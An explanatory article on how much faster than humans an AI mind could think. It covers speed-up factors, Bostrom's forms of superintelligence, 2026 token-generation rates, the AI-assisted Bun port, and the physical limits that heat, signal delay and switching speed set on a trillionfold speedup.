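# Thinking a trillion times faster than humans: superhuman speed and the intelligence explosion

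## What does it mean to think a trillion times faster than a human?

Superhuman speed of thought is the hypothetical ability of a machine to do the intellectual work of a human mind in far less time. The idea is part of the wider discussion of superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at almost every kind of intellectual work. Writers have proposed speeds from ten times to billions of times that of a human, and figures of a trillion or more also circulate. Some of these figures describe how fast a single mind would run, while others describe the total amount of thinking all machines would do.

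The mathematician Irving John Good made the founding argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to runaway improvement that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

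Good's definition doesn't mention speed. Neither does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, does include speed. Its superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. A trillionfold speedup is 100 billion times greater than that.

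### Speed-up factor and subjective time

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of seconds of human-equivalent thinking that a system does in one second of clock time. Subjective time is the amount of that thinking, measured by how long a human would need for it, so that

subjective time = k × clock time.

Subjective time measures how much thinking a system does, whether or not the system is conscious. A system with k = 10 that works for an hour does ten subjective hours of thinking.

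| Speed-up factor k | One clock second becomes | One clock day becomes | One subjective second lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days | a tenth of a second |
| 10^4 (ten thousand) | 2 hours 47 minutes | 27 years | a tenth of a millisecond |
| 10^6 (a million) | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | a microsecond |
| 10^12 (a trillion) | 31,700 years | 2.7 billion years | a picosecond |

In one day, a mind with k = 10^12 (the last row) would experience more than half the age of the Earth in subjective time.

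The definition depends heavily on the words "human-equivalent". A pocket calculator multiplies far faster than any person, but it has no k for thinking in general because it can't do other mental tasks, such as planning a holiday. The clearest case is a whole brain emulation, which is hypothetical software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to think as that brain does. On a computer twice as fast, the emulation would do everything in half the time, so a single k applies to all its thinking. An AI system built on other principles may be a thousand times faster than a person at one task and slower at another, so a single k for it is at best an average over some chosen set of tasks.

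### Serial speed and throughput

"Faster" can refer to serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought runs, where each step has to wait for the one before. Throughput is the total thinking per second by all copies together. If N copies each think s times as fast as a person, their combined throughput is N × s times that of one person.

A throughput of a trillion could therefore come from one mind with s = 10^12, a million copies that each think a million times faster than a person, or a trillion copies at ordinary human speed. The trillion copies would be equivalent to about 120 times the world's present population working around the clock. Only the single mind would have subjective seconds that last a picosecond. If a proof takes a person a full day of steps that each depend on the last, the trillion human-speed copies would also need a day for it, although they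 could finish a trillion different proofs in that time.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's work, gives an everyday example. Someone who thinks and acts at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one would, depending on how much they vary and whether they find a clever way to divide the search. The fast mind can mostly replace the ten people, because it can do their jobs in turn and finish them all in a day, but they can't do ten days of its work in one day if each step depends on the last. The guide notes an exception, which is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though one fast system might also vary its approach over time.

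Builders of AI systems can use additional computing power to run sequential computation faster or to run more computation in parallel. Genewein and colleagues call these options depth and breadth, and count both as advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. The claim that machines will think a trillion times faster than humans is far stronger if it refers to depth.

### Bostrom's three forms

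In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but multiple orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

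These figures hold up. At k = 10^6, eight clock hours are eight million subjective hours, or about 913 years without a break. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to work that many hours, so the millennium is, if anything, an understatement.

The book's best-known example is less exact. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed whose flesh-and-blood friend drops a teacup. The cup falls towards the carpet over several hours, giving the fast mind time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But a cup takes only 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 subjective minutes at k = 10^4. A fall lasting three subjective hours would require a drop of nearly six metres. The error doesn't affect his point that the physical world would seem almost to stand still. At k = 10^12, the one-metre fall would last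 about 14,000 subjective years.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. In the terms above, MegaEarth has a throughput factor of a million and a serial speed-up of one, because nobody there thinks any faster than people do now.

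A million times as many thinkers may not produce anything like a million times as many ideas. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that they would not, reporting that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. Others in the discussion replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The commenter had not put the data online, so this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which explanation is right. Bostrom accepts that numbers are sometimes a poor substitute for talent. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and it is far from clear that a large group of mediocre writers could have produced its equal.

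The remaining form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom points out that elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains, yet they lack complex structured language and can make only limited long-term plans, so the difference must lie largely in how human brains are organised. A quality superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants or chimpanzees, a gap that speed alone wouldn't obviously produce.

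Bostrom argues that a speed superintelligence would do best at tasks with a long series of steps that must happen in order, while a collective superintelligence would do best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence could grasp problems that the other two, in practice, could not grasp directly. He also argues that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so a mind that begins with only speed need not remain limited to it.

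### Where the large factors come from

Most large speed-up factors start from a comparison of components. Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second and the rate of a modern microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million, in a book passage that the research organisation AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Signal speeds differ by a similar factor, at 120 metres a second or less along nerve fibres and 300 million metres a second for light.

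Ten million is the ratio of component speeds, not of speeds of thought. One tick of a processor and one spike of a neuron do very different amounts of work, and the brain uses an enormous number of neurons at once. We can see how much this matters from Bostrom's 1998 paper, where he estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. The upper figure is the product of about 10^11 neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The lower one comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the human retina with computer programs that do a similar job and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

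A single 2 GHz processor that performs one such operation per cycle would need 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to match one second of a brain's activity on the lower estimate, and about 19 months on the upper one. Its k is therefore between 0.00002 and 0.00000002, even though its components are ten million times faster than neurons. In the 1960s, Good expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

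So a fast artificial mind needs a great deal of hardware side by side. Suppose that it has enough. What then limits its speed is the number of machine steps that have to happen one after another to do the work of one neural spike, and this is the case that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work through in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). With f for the number of times a transistor can switch each second, n for the number of times a neuron can fire each second, and d for the number of serial switches per spike, the speed-up is

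k = f / (n × d).

Yudkowsky and Soares take transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire a hundred times a second. With f = 10^9 and n = 100, the component ratio is again 10^7. They then allow d = 1,000, supposing that each spike passes through 999 interactions, that each interaction changes the next, and that a cleverer circuit couldn't skip any of them. Dividing 10^7 by 1,000 leaves k = 10,000.

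The way the brain computes lends the approach some support. Bostrom points out that, because neurons are so slow, anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. Human thought must then be broad and shallow, with many steps in parallel and few in sequence, and parallel hardware can in principle run that kind of computation quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer 10,000 as an estimate of what existing transistors would allow if somebody knew how to arrange them, not as a forecast. Nobody does know how, and the AI systems now in use have a quite different structure, so their speed has to be measured. The thousand steps cover only the information that a spike carries, and leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed well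 over a thousand serial switches. They also concede that a simpler design, with every neuron either on or off and all the rules fixed in circuitry, would probably be too crude to do a brain's work and could not learn.

By the same formula, a trillionfold speedup (k = 10^12) with d = 1,000 would require transistors that switch 10^17 times a second, a hundred million times the rate used in the calculation. Even with a single switch per spike, they would have to switch 10^14 times a second. Whether physics permits such rates is a separate question.

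### Who counts in trillions

The most famous figure of this size comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that before 2100 the machine part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than the unaided human mind. A trillion trillions is 10^24. Kurzweil expects all machine intelligence to merge with human minds, and his figure describes its combined power across every processor it runs on, so we can't use it to work out how long one thought would take.

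Kurzweil's numbers for the speed of individual minds are much smaller. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes a passage in which he imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and working 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, which follows from their serial speed (k = 1,000). He then adds that an hour would yield a century of progress. Speed alone can't account for this, because an hour at k = 1,000 is only about six weeks of subjective time. But together the 1,000 scientists would do a million hours of work in that hour, or about 114 years' worth. The claim about a century therefore works only as a statement about their combined throughput (or about their greater intelligence, which Kurzweil also assumes).

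Forecasts of computing power lead to similarly large numbers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10^10, enough to run ten billion AI instances for every one that can run today, more than there are people. Two more years would bring the total increase to a trillionfold. They stress how uncertain each factor is. Without the growth in spending, they assume that running costs fall only about fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over a decade.

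Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim about the speed of a single mind, writing that the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". Bostrom's examples go up to a million times human speed, and Kurzweil's scientists think a thousand times faster. A serial speed-up of a trillion is at least several hundred times greater than even the billions, and neither Kurzweil's total nor the trend in effective compute is evidence for it.

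## How fast do today's AI systems think compared with people?

The most widely used AI systems are large language models, which usually write text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a common rule of thumb is that it averages three quarters of an English word, or about four characters. Many models also reason in tokens, writing a long chain of thought before they answer. Tokens per second is therefore the most convenient measure of their serial speed, although converting it into a speed-up over humans takes some care.

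### Tokens per second

The table gives some rates from early November 2026 from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and some models use only part of them for each token. The last column compares each rate with speech at 150 words a minute, the figure LLM Stats' *LLM Leaderboard* gives for a podcast.

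| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion (95 billion per token) | 39 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | not public | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | not public | 89 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | not public | 94 | 28 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 160 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | about 120 billion | 204 | 61 |

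The fastest models on the list aren't necessarily the most capable. Celeris-1, the fastest, reached 1,581 tokens a second but has no score on the site's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the third fastest at 428 tokens a second, scores 14 on that index, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60.

Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same Claude model up to 2.5 times faster, which for Opus 5.5 would mean about 235 tokens a second. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon claims over 400 tokens a second for its programming model Ergo on its standard AI chip, and up to 2,200 with a new specialised chip that handles the token-by-token writing. Amazon opened a limited preview of that system on 1 December 2026. At 2,200 tokens a second, Ergo would write about 660 times as fast as a person speaks.

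### Comparing tokens with human output

At 67 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra writes about 3,000 words a minute. This is perhaps 12 times as fast as an adult reads (250 words a minute) and 75 times as fast as an ordinary typist types (40 words a minute).

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of information rates in human behaviour, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that tasks as different as typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits a second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts but the force of the keystroke doesn't, because pressing harder doesn't change the text.

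Typing speed in bits per second is the number of characters typed per second times the information in each character. English carries 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, so a fast typist typing eight letters a second produces 8 to 12 bits a second. GPT-6 Astra's 67 tokens a second are about 270 characters, or roughly 270 to 400 bits, which is 27 to 40 times the human rate. Ergo's top speed would be about a thousand times the human rate.

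These ratios compare the reasoning a model writes out with the small part of human thinking that people express through speech or hand movements, so none of them measures how much faster a model thinks than a person. A chess player, for example, may think for ten minutes and then produce only a few bits of information by moving one piece.

Tokens also aren't a fixed unit of thought. On the same benchmark, reasoning models may write orders of magnitude more tokens than models that answer directly, as *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) notes. Let r be the number of tokens a model writes per second and n the number it needs, one after another, to finish a task. Leaving out any time spent waiting for other software,

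k = human time × r / n.

Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes, and a model writes 67 tokens a second. If the model needs 2,000 tokens to solve the problem, it finishes in 30 seconds, so k = 20. If it needs 40,000, it takes ten minutes, so k = 1.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes 3.1 minutes per Intelligence Index task at its lowest effort setting and scores 43. At the highest setting, it writes about five times as many tokens, takes 19.2 minutes per task and scores 57. Its token rate is nearly the same at both settings.

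### Why one chain of thought is hard to speed up

A model computes each new token from the earlier ones, so it can't write its hundredth token until it has written the ninety-ninth. Some systems partly avoid this by guessing several tokens with little compute and checking them together, but they have to discard the wrong guesses. The speed at which a model writes therefore depends mostly on how long each step takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the minimum time per step.

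For every token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the model has N parameters that take up p bytes each, and the memory delivers B bytes a second, one chip needs at least

p × N / B

seconds per token. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has eight billion parameters of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip reads 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds for this model. That caps the speed at about 210 tokens a second, however quickly the chip does arithmetic.

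Splitting the weights over G chips lets them all read at once. But each chip then holds only part of every result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the next step can begin. Erdil counts four such exchanges in each of the model's L layers, the successive stages of calculation that every token passes through. With h for the time a message takes to get from one chip to the next (about a microsecond), his simplest model gives

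time per token = 8 × L × h × (√G − 1) + p × N / (G × B).

Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond some number of chips the model slows down. Llama 3 8B is fastest on 11 chips, at up to 966 tokens a second, which is less than five times its speed on a single chip. Llama 3 70B peaks at 234 tokens a second on 26 chips, where the exchanges take about 2.6 of the 4.3 milliseconds per token. GPT-4 peaks at 56 tokens a second on 173 chips, based on an outside report of its design. As a rule of thumb, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger runs about ten times slower on the same hardware.

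These are upper limits for short prompts on one generation of chips. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia hardware served the two Llama models at about 400 and 150 tokens a second. Amazon's new chip removes much of the reading delay by keeping its memory on the chip itself. OpenAI built its Jalapeño chip to reduce data movement and communication delays, and claims total response times 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter than on the Nvidia systems it tested, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*.

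The need to read the weights also creates a trade-off between speed and cost. Once a chip has fetched the weights, it can use them to write the next token for many users, so serving users in large batches makes each token cheaper. But the chips must exchange more data for a larger batch, which slows down every user's tokens. A provider that wants maximum speed must serve fewer users at once and use its hardware less efficiently.

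Erdil calculates that if networks could carry unlimited data, the fastest possible tokens would cost only about three times as much as the cheapest. He considers this unrealistic and expects a much wider range of costs in practice. Market prices roughly show the trade-off, although they include profit margins. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic charged up to six times the standard price for its 2.5-fold speed-up at launch. For the newer Fable 5.2, it charges double the standard price ($80 instead of $40 per million output tokens), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

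### Times for whole tasks

The best-documented large project is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. The job took 11 days with about 50 automated workflows and cost about $165,000.

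The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claudes in parallel, and they translated the code in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of every change. None of the code compiled yet, and Claude took about another 12 hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process, reading outputs and changing the instructions when something went wrong.

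The port took 11 days instead of a year, so the operation as a whole was 33 times faster. If Sumner's small team had four people each working 2,000 hours a year, the port would have taken them 8,000 hours of work. The Claudes finished it in 264 clock hours, which is about 30 times the throughput of one person at work. Each of the 64 Claudes therefore averaged about half of human speed, or slightly more than human speed if the team had ten people. The Claudes did not all run for the full 11 days, so each was faster than this while working. Still, the calculation provides no evidence of the speedup of 20 times or more that token rates suggest.

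The two-day translation supports the same conclusion. The 64 Claudes translated 535,496 lines in 48 hours, an average of about three lines a minute each, or less than one token of the original code per second. Claude Fable 5.1, a later model in the same family, writes 62 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The Claudes presumably spent most of their time reading, reasoning, reviewing and waiting for other software.

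Bun is limited evidence about other projects. Nobody has done the port by hand, so the figure of a year is one engineer's estimate. The project also suited parallel work unusually well, because copies of Claude could translate different files at the same time and a test suite with a million checks could catch their errors.

Other companies' comparisons are less detailed. OpenAI says its model improved the design of an AMD graphics chip by up to 14%, which it describes as roughly a year of progress in under five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. Amazon says its agents, running hundreds of experiments at once, took about a week to do chip-design work that had taken engineers months. Both companies benefit from reporting impressive figures, and comparisons of calendar time don't separate the speed of each agent from the number of agents.

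METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. It measures the length of tasks a model can handle, although it looks like a speed comparison. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about ten hours, whether the model itself needs 20 minutes or two days.

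To calculate k from a time horizon, we would also need to know how long the model took. Some benchmarks report only the model's time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is nearly twice as fast, but we can't tell from these figures how either model compares with a person.

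### How much of the advantage is serial speed?

A single copy of one of the most capable models mostly produces text at 15 to 40 times the speed of human speech, and much faster on special hardware. For whole projects, the evidence supports a much smaller advantage for a single copy, perhaps a few times human speed or less. In the Bun port, most of the gain came from running dozens of copies day and night.

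Throughput is also growing faster than ordinary serial speed. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) reports that most providers delivered 50 to 200 tokens a second in 2024, while the chip company Groq exceeded 400. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, but most still run within that range. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's installed capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The estimate is based on how many requests a chip can serve at once, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. This capacity is theoretical, and in a test with one large model, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered only about half of its calculated throughput. Epoch expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next generation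 of chips should bring a smaller improvement than the last.

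## Could a machine run one mind a trillion times faster?

A mind with k = 10^12 would need components that switch between 10^14 and 10^17 times a second, as we saw earlier. Physics allows more than enough computation for this, but a machine with the brain's internal timing would have to be smaller than a red blood cell while giving off megawatts of heat.

### How many operations physics allows

To compute, a machine has to pass from one physical state to a distinguishably different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that step. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that it takes at least

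t = h / 4E,

where E is the machine's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this limit. One that runs through a long series of different states manages at most half that rate, or 2E/h steps a second. An extra joule therefore buys no more than about 3 × 10^33 extra operations a second, and dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total.

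Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar ceiling in the 1960s. He combined E = mc^2 with quantum uncertainty to get mc^2/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of computer. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation, and the physicist Rolf Landauer complained that people were publishing formulas anyone could write on a napkin over lunch. The Margolus-Levitin result gives a proven ceiling of the same order.

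Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied that result to an ideal computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy went into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also make errors, and correcting them would produce heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun.

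A kilogram of ordinary solid matter, a more useful yardstick, contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in all. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds from gravity that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times tighter for serial computation. But for a computer made of atomic nuclei, the limit falls only to 10^39 operations per second.

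In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the answer. The method he trusts most is to estimate how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on two numbers) a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory and communication to keep the processors busy. He also warns that neuroscience has no consensus on the question.

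Neither energy nor matter is an obstacle to running one mind a trillion times faster. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the speedup takes 10^27 operations a second. That rate requires a third of a microjoule of energy by the Margolus-Levitin formula, and a tenth of a nanogram of matter by Lloyd's figure of 10^40 operations a second per kilogram.

The ceiling of 10^15 switches a second for each component is more serious. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives the same number for molecules and explains that faster switching involves more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, so the material breaks up. With 100 spikes a second and d switches in a row per spike, the fastest possible molecular computer has

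k = 10^15 / (100 × d) = 10^13 / d.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand switches per spike, which limits the speedup, k, to ten billion. A trillionfold speedup would leave only ten switches per spike.

### Signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal needs at least

t = distance / c

to cross a machine, where c is 300 million metres a second. Sandberg measures how much this matters by dividing the crossing time by the time that one processing step takes. For the human brain the ratio is about one. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second and cover the 10 centimetres or so of a brain in about a millisecond, which is also roughly the time scale on which neurons work. A mind that speeds up and keeps this ratio has to shrink in proportion.

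Sandberg's later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a wider range for delays in the brain, from a few milliseconds to 100. With 10 milliseconds as a middle value, the greatest width of a machine that keeps the brain's proportions is

width = c × 0.01 seconds / k, or 3,000 kilometres / k.

Light is so much faster than nerve signals that an electronic mind could still be larger than a human brain at k = 10 million.

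### The heat of erased bits

Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The reason is that the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit to zero, the information about its old value has to go somewhere, and if it doesn't go into another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules.

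The principle also limits the brain. Running on 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and Carlsmith uses this kind of calculation to set an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. He doesn't consider the method conclusive, but his other methods give lower estimates.

### One mind at a trillion times human speed

We can combine these limits in a rough calculation of our own. We assume that a signal crosses the brain in 10 milliseconds, that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and that the machine is a solid cube at room temperature that erases one bit per operation. This last assumption favors the machine, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic erases many more bits.

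| Speed-up factor k | Time for a signal to cross | Greatest width | Number of atoms | Minimum heat | Heat per square centimetre of surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 (a million) | 10 nanoseconds | 3 metres | 10^30 | 3 watts | 5 millionths of a watt |
| 10^9 (a billion) | 10 picoseconds | 3 millimetres | 10^21 | 3 kilowatts | 5,000 watts |
| 10^12 (a trillion) | 10 femtoseconds | 3 micrometres | 10^12 | 3 megawatts | 5 trillion watts |

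The trillionfold machine has too few atoms to hold a human mind. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons), or a hundred for every atom in the cube. Moravec estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that software equivalent to a brain would fit in less than 10^15 bits. The densest molecular memory Sandberg describes uses about ten atoms per bit, so the cube would hold only 10^11 bits, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure. Every atom would also have to perform 10^15 operations a second, the rate at which molecules break up.

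The heat is a much bigger problem. According to Sandberg's essay, current processors give off somewhat less than 100 watts per square centimetre, about 50 billion times less than the cube would. Ordinary matter melts by about 3,600 kelvin, and at that temperature a cube three micrometres wide can radiate only half a milliwatt. In his 1999 paper, Sandberg considers a molecular computer that gives off nearly the same three megawatts from a full cubic centimetre, and concludes that it would vaporise. The trillionfold mind would produce this heat in a volume nearly 40 billion times smaller.

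Other plausible inputs don't make the machine workable. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a power of between 30 kilowatts and 300 megawatts. If we assume a signal takes 100 milliseconds to cross the brain, the cube can be 30 micrometres wide and have ten atoms per synapse, but its heat per square centimetre falls only a hundredfold.

### Which assumptions could give way

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, by using only steps that can be run backwards. Engineers have built circuits on this principle, and Lloyd reports that they give off considerably less heat.

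But a reversible computer still has to correct its errors, and each correction erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right one. Taking in information from an unpredictable world also causes erasures. At 3,600 kelvin, the three-micrometre cube could perform only about one erasure per 70 billion operations. Reversible computing also works best when it is slow. In the model in Sandberg's essay, reducing a machine's speed to 3% cuts its heat a thousandfold, which favours large, slow computers over small, fast ones.

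The machine also doesn't have to copy the brain's timing. A mind that needed less communication between its parts could run on a larger machine, which would be easier to cool. A machine giving off three megawatts at 100 watts per square centimetre would have to be about 70 centimetres wide. Light crosses that distance in 2.3 nanoseconds, which is nearly 40 subjective minutes at k = 10^12, so each side of the machine would have to work for that long before it could receive a signal from the other. A team can do a lot of useful work with delays that long, but a person's train of thought depends on distant parts of the brain exchanging signals many times a second.

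Exotic matter could solve the storage problem. Sandberg calculates that matter as dense as a white dwarf star might store 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, enough to give the cube over a thousand times Moravec's requirement. Reactions in nuclear matter, which makes up neutron stars, take around 4 × 10^-24 seconds, so switches made from it could in theory be hundreds of millions of times faster than molecular ones. But nobody knows whether nuclear matter can form the stable structures that a computer needs, and in nature only the gravity of a star keeps matter at such densities.

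Shrinking a computer of a given mass allows its computation to be more serial, and Lloyd considers the limiting case, a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds and could perform at most 10^32 operations on 10^16 bits in that time. This assumes that the radiation from an evaporating black hole carries information about what went into it. Lloyd adds that no known technology could compress a computer that far.

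### How fast could a single mind run?

In the table, a thousandfold increase in speed multiplies the heat per square centimetre by a billion. With a speedup of k, the number of operations per second grows with k while the surface area shrinks with k², so the heat per unit of surface grows with k³. The ceiling on speed is therefore fairly insensitive to the inputs. Even if Carlsmith's central estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the ceiling changes by less than a factor of five.

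The ceiling is about k = 300 million for a cube that erases one bit per operation at Landauer's minimum and sheds 100 watts per square centimetre. An Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700 watts for about 10^15 operations a second, which is over 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit per operation. At that efficiency, the ceiling falls to about 400,000. Designers could raise both ceilings by pumping coolant through the interior, but that would leave less room for processors.

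These ceilings are consistent with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Speeds tens of thousands or even millions of times human speed look physically possible. A billionfold speedup would need reversible computing, much better cooling or a mind that sends fewer signals across itself. A trillionfold speedup would need several such changes at once, and the switches would still be close to the limit for molecular matter.

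Cost may limit a mind's speed before physics does. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of whole brain emulations, or "ems". Running an em twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, so Hanson, an economist, expects cost to rise in proportion to speed until around a million times human speed, and more steeply after that. His typical em is about a thousand times faster than a human. Hanson also ties speed to body size, because a smaller body can move and react more quickly. An em that thinks a thousand times faster would suit a robot body about two millimetres tall. By the same rule, a mind a trillion times faster than a human's would need a body about two trillionths of a metre tall, much smaller than an atom.

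Sandberg reaches a similar view of very fast minds from physics. He argues that designers can't keep making individual processors more powerful, so further gains must come from running many in parallel, but he doesn't name a top speed. He concludes that both small, fast systems and huge, slow ones appear possible in principle. He leaves out limits from software and mathematics, which he thinks might be harder barriers than physics.

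He combines speed with size through a hierarchy. Human reflexes and much of perception run on fast local circuits, while slower processes involving the whole brain intervene when necessary. A larger mind could have many more such levels, with the lowest running at enormous speed and the highest much more slowly.

Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer called Zeus shows how slow the top level could become. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, and its components switch about once every picosecond. Yet light takes 30 milliseconds to travel from its centre to its surface, longer than the 10 milliseconds we assumed for a signal to cross a brain. Zeus could do vastly more thinking than humanity, but any thought that involved all of it would be no faster than a human one.

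### A trillion brains' worth of thinking

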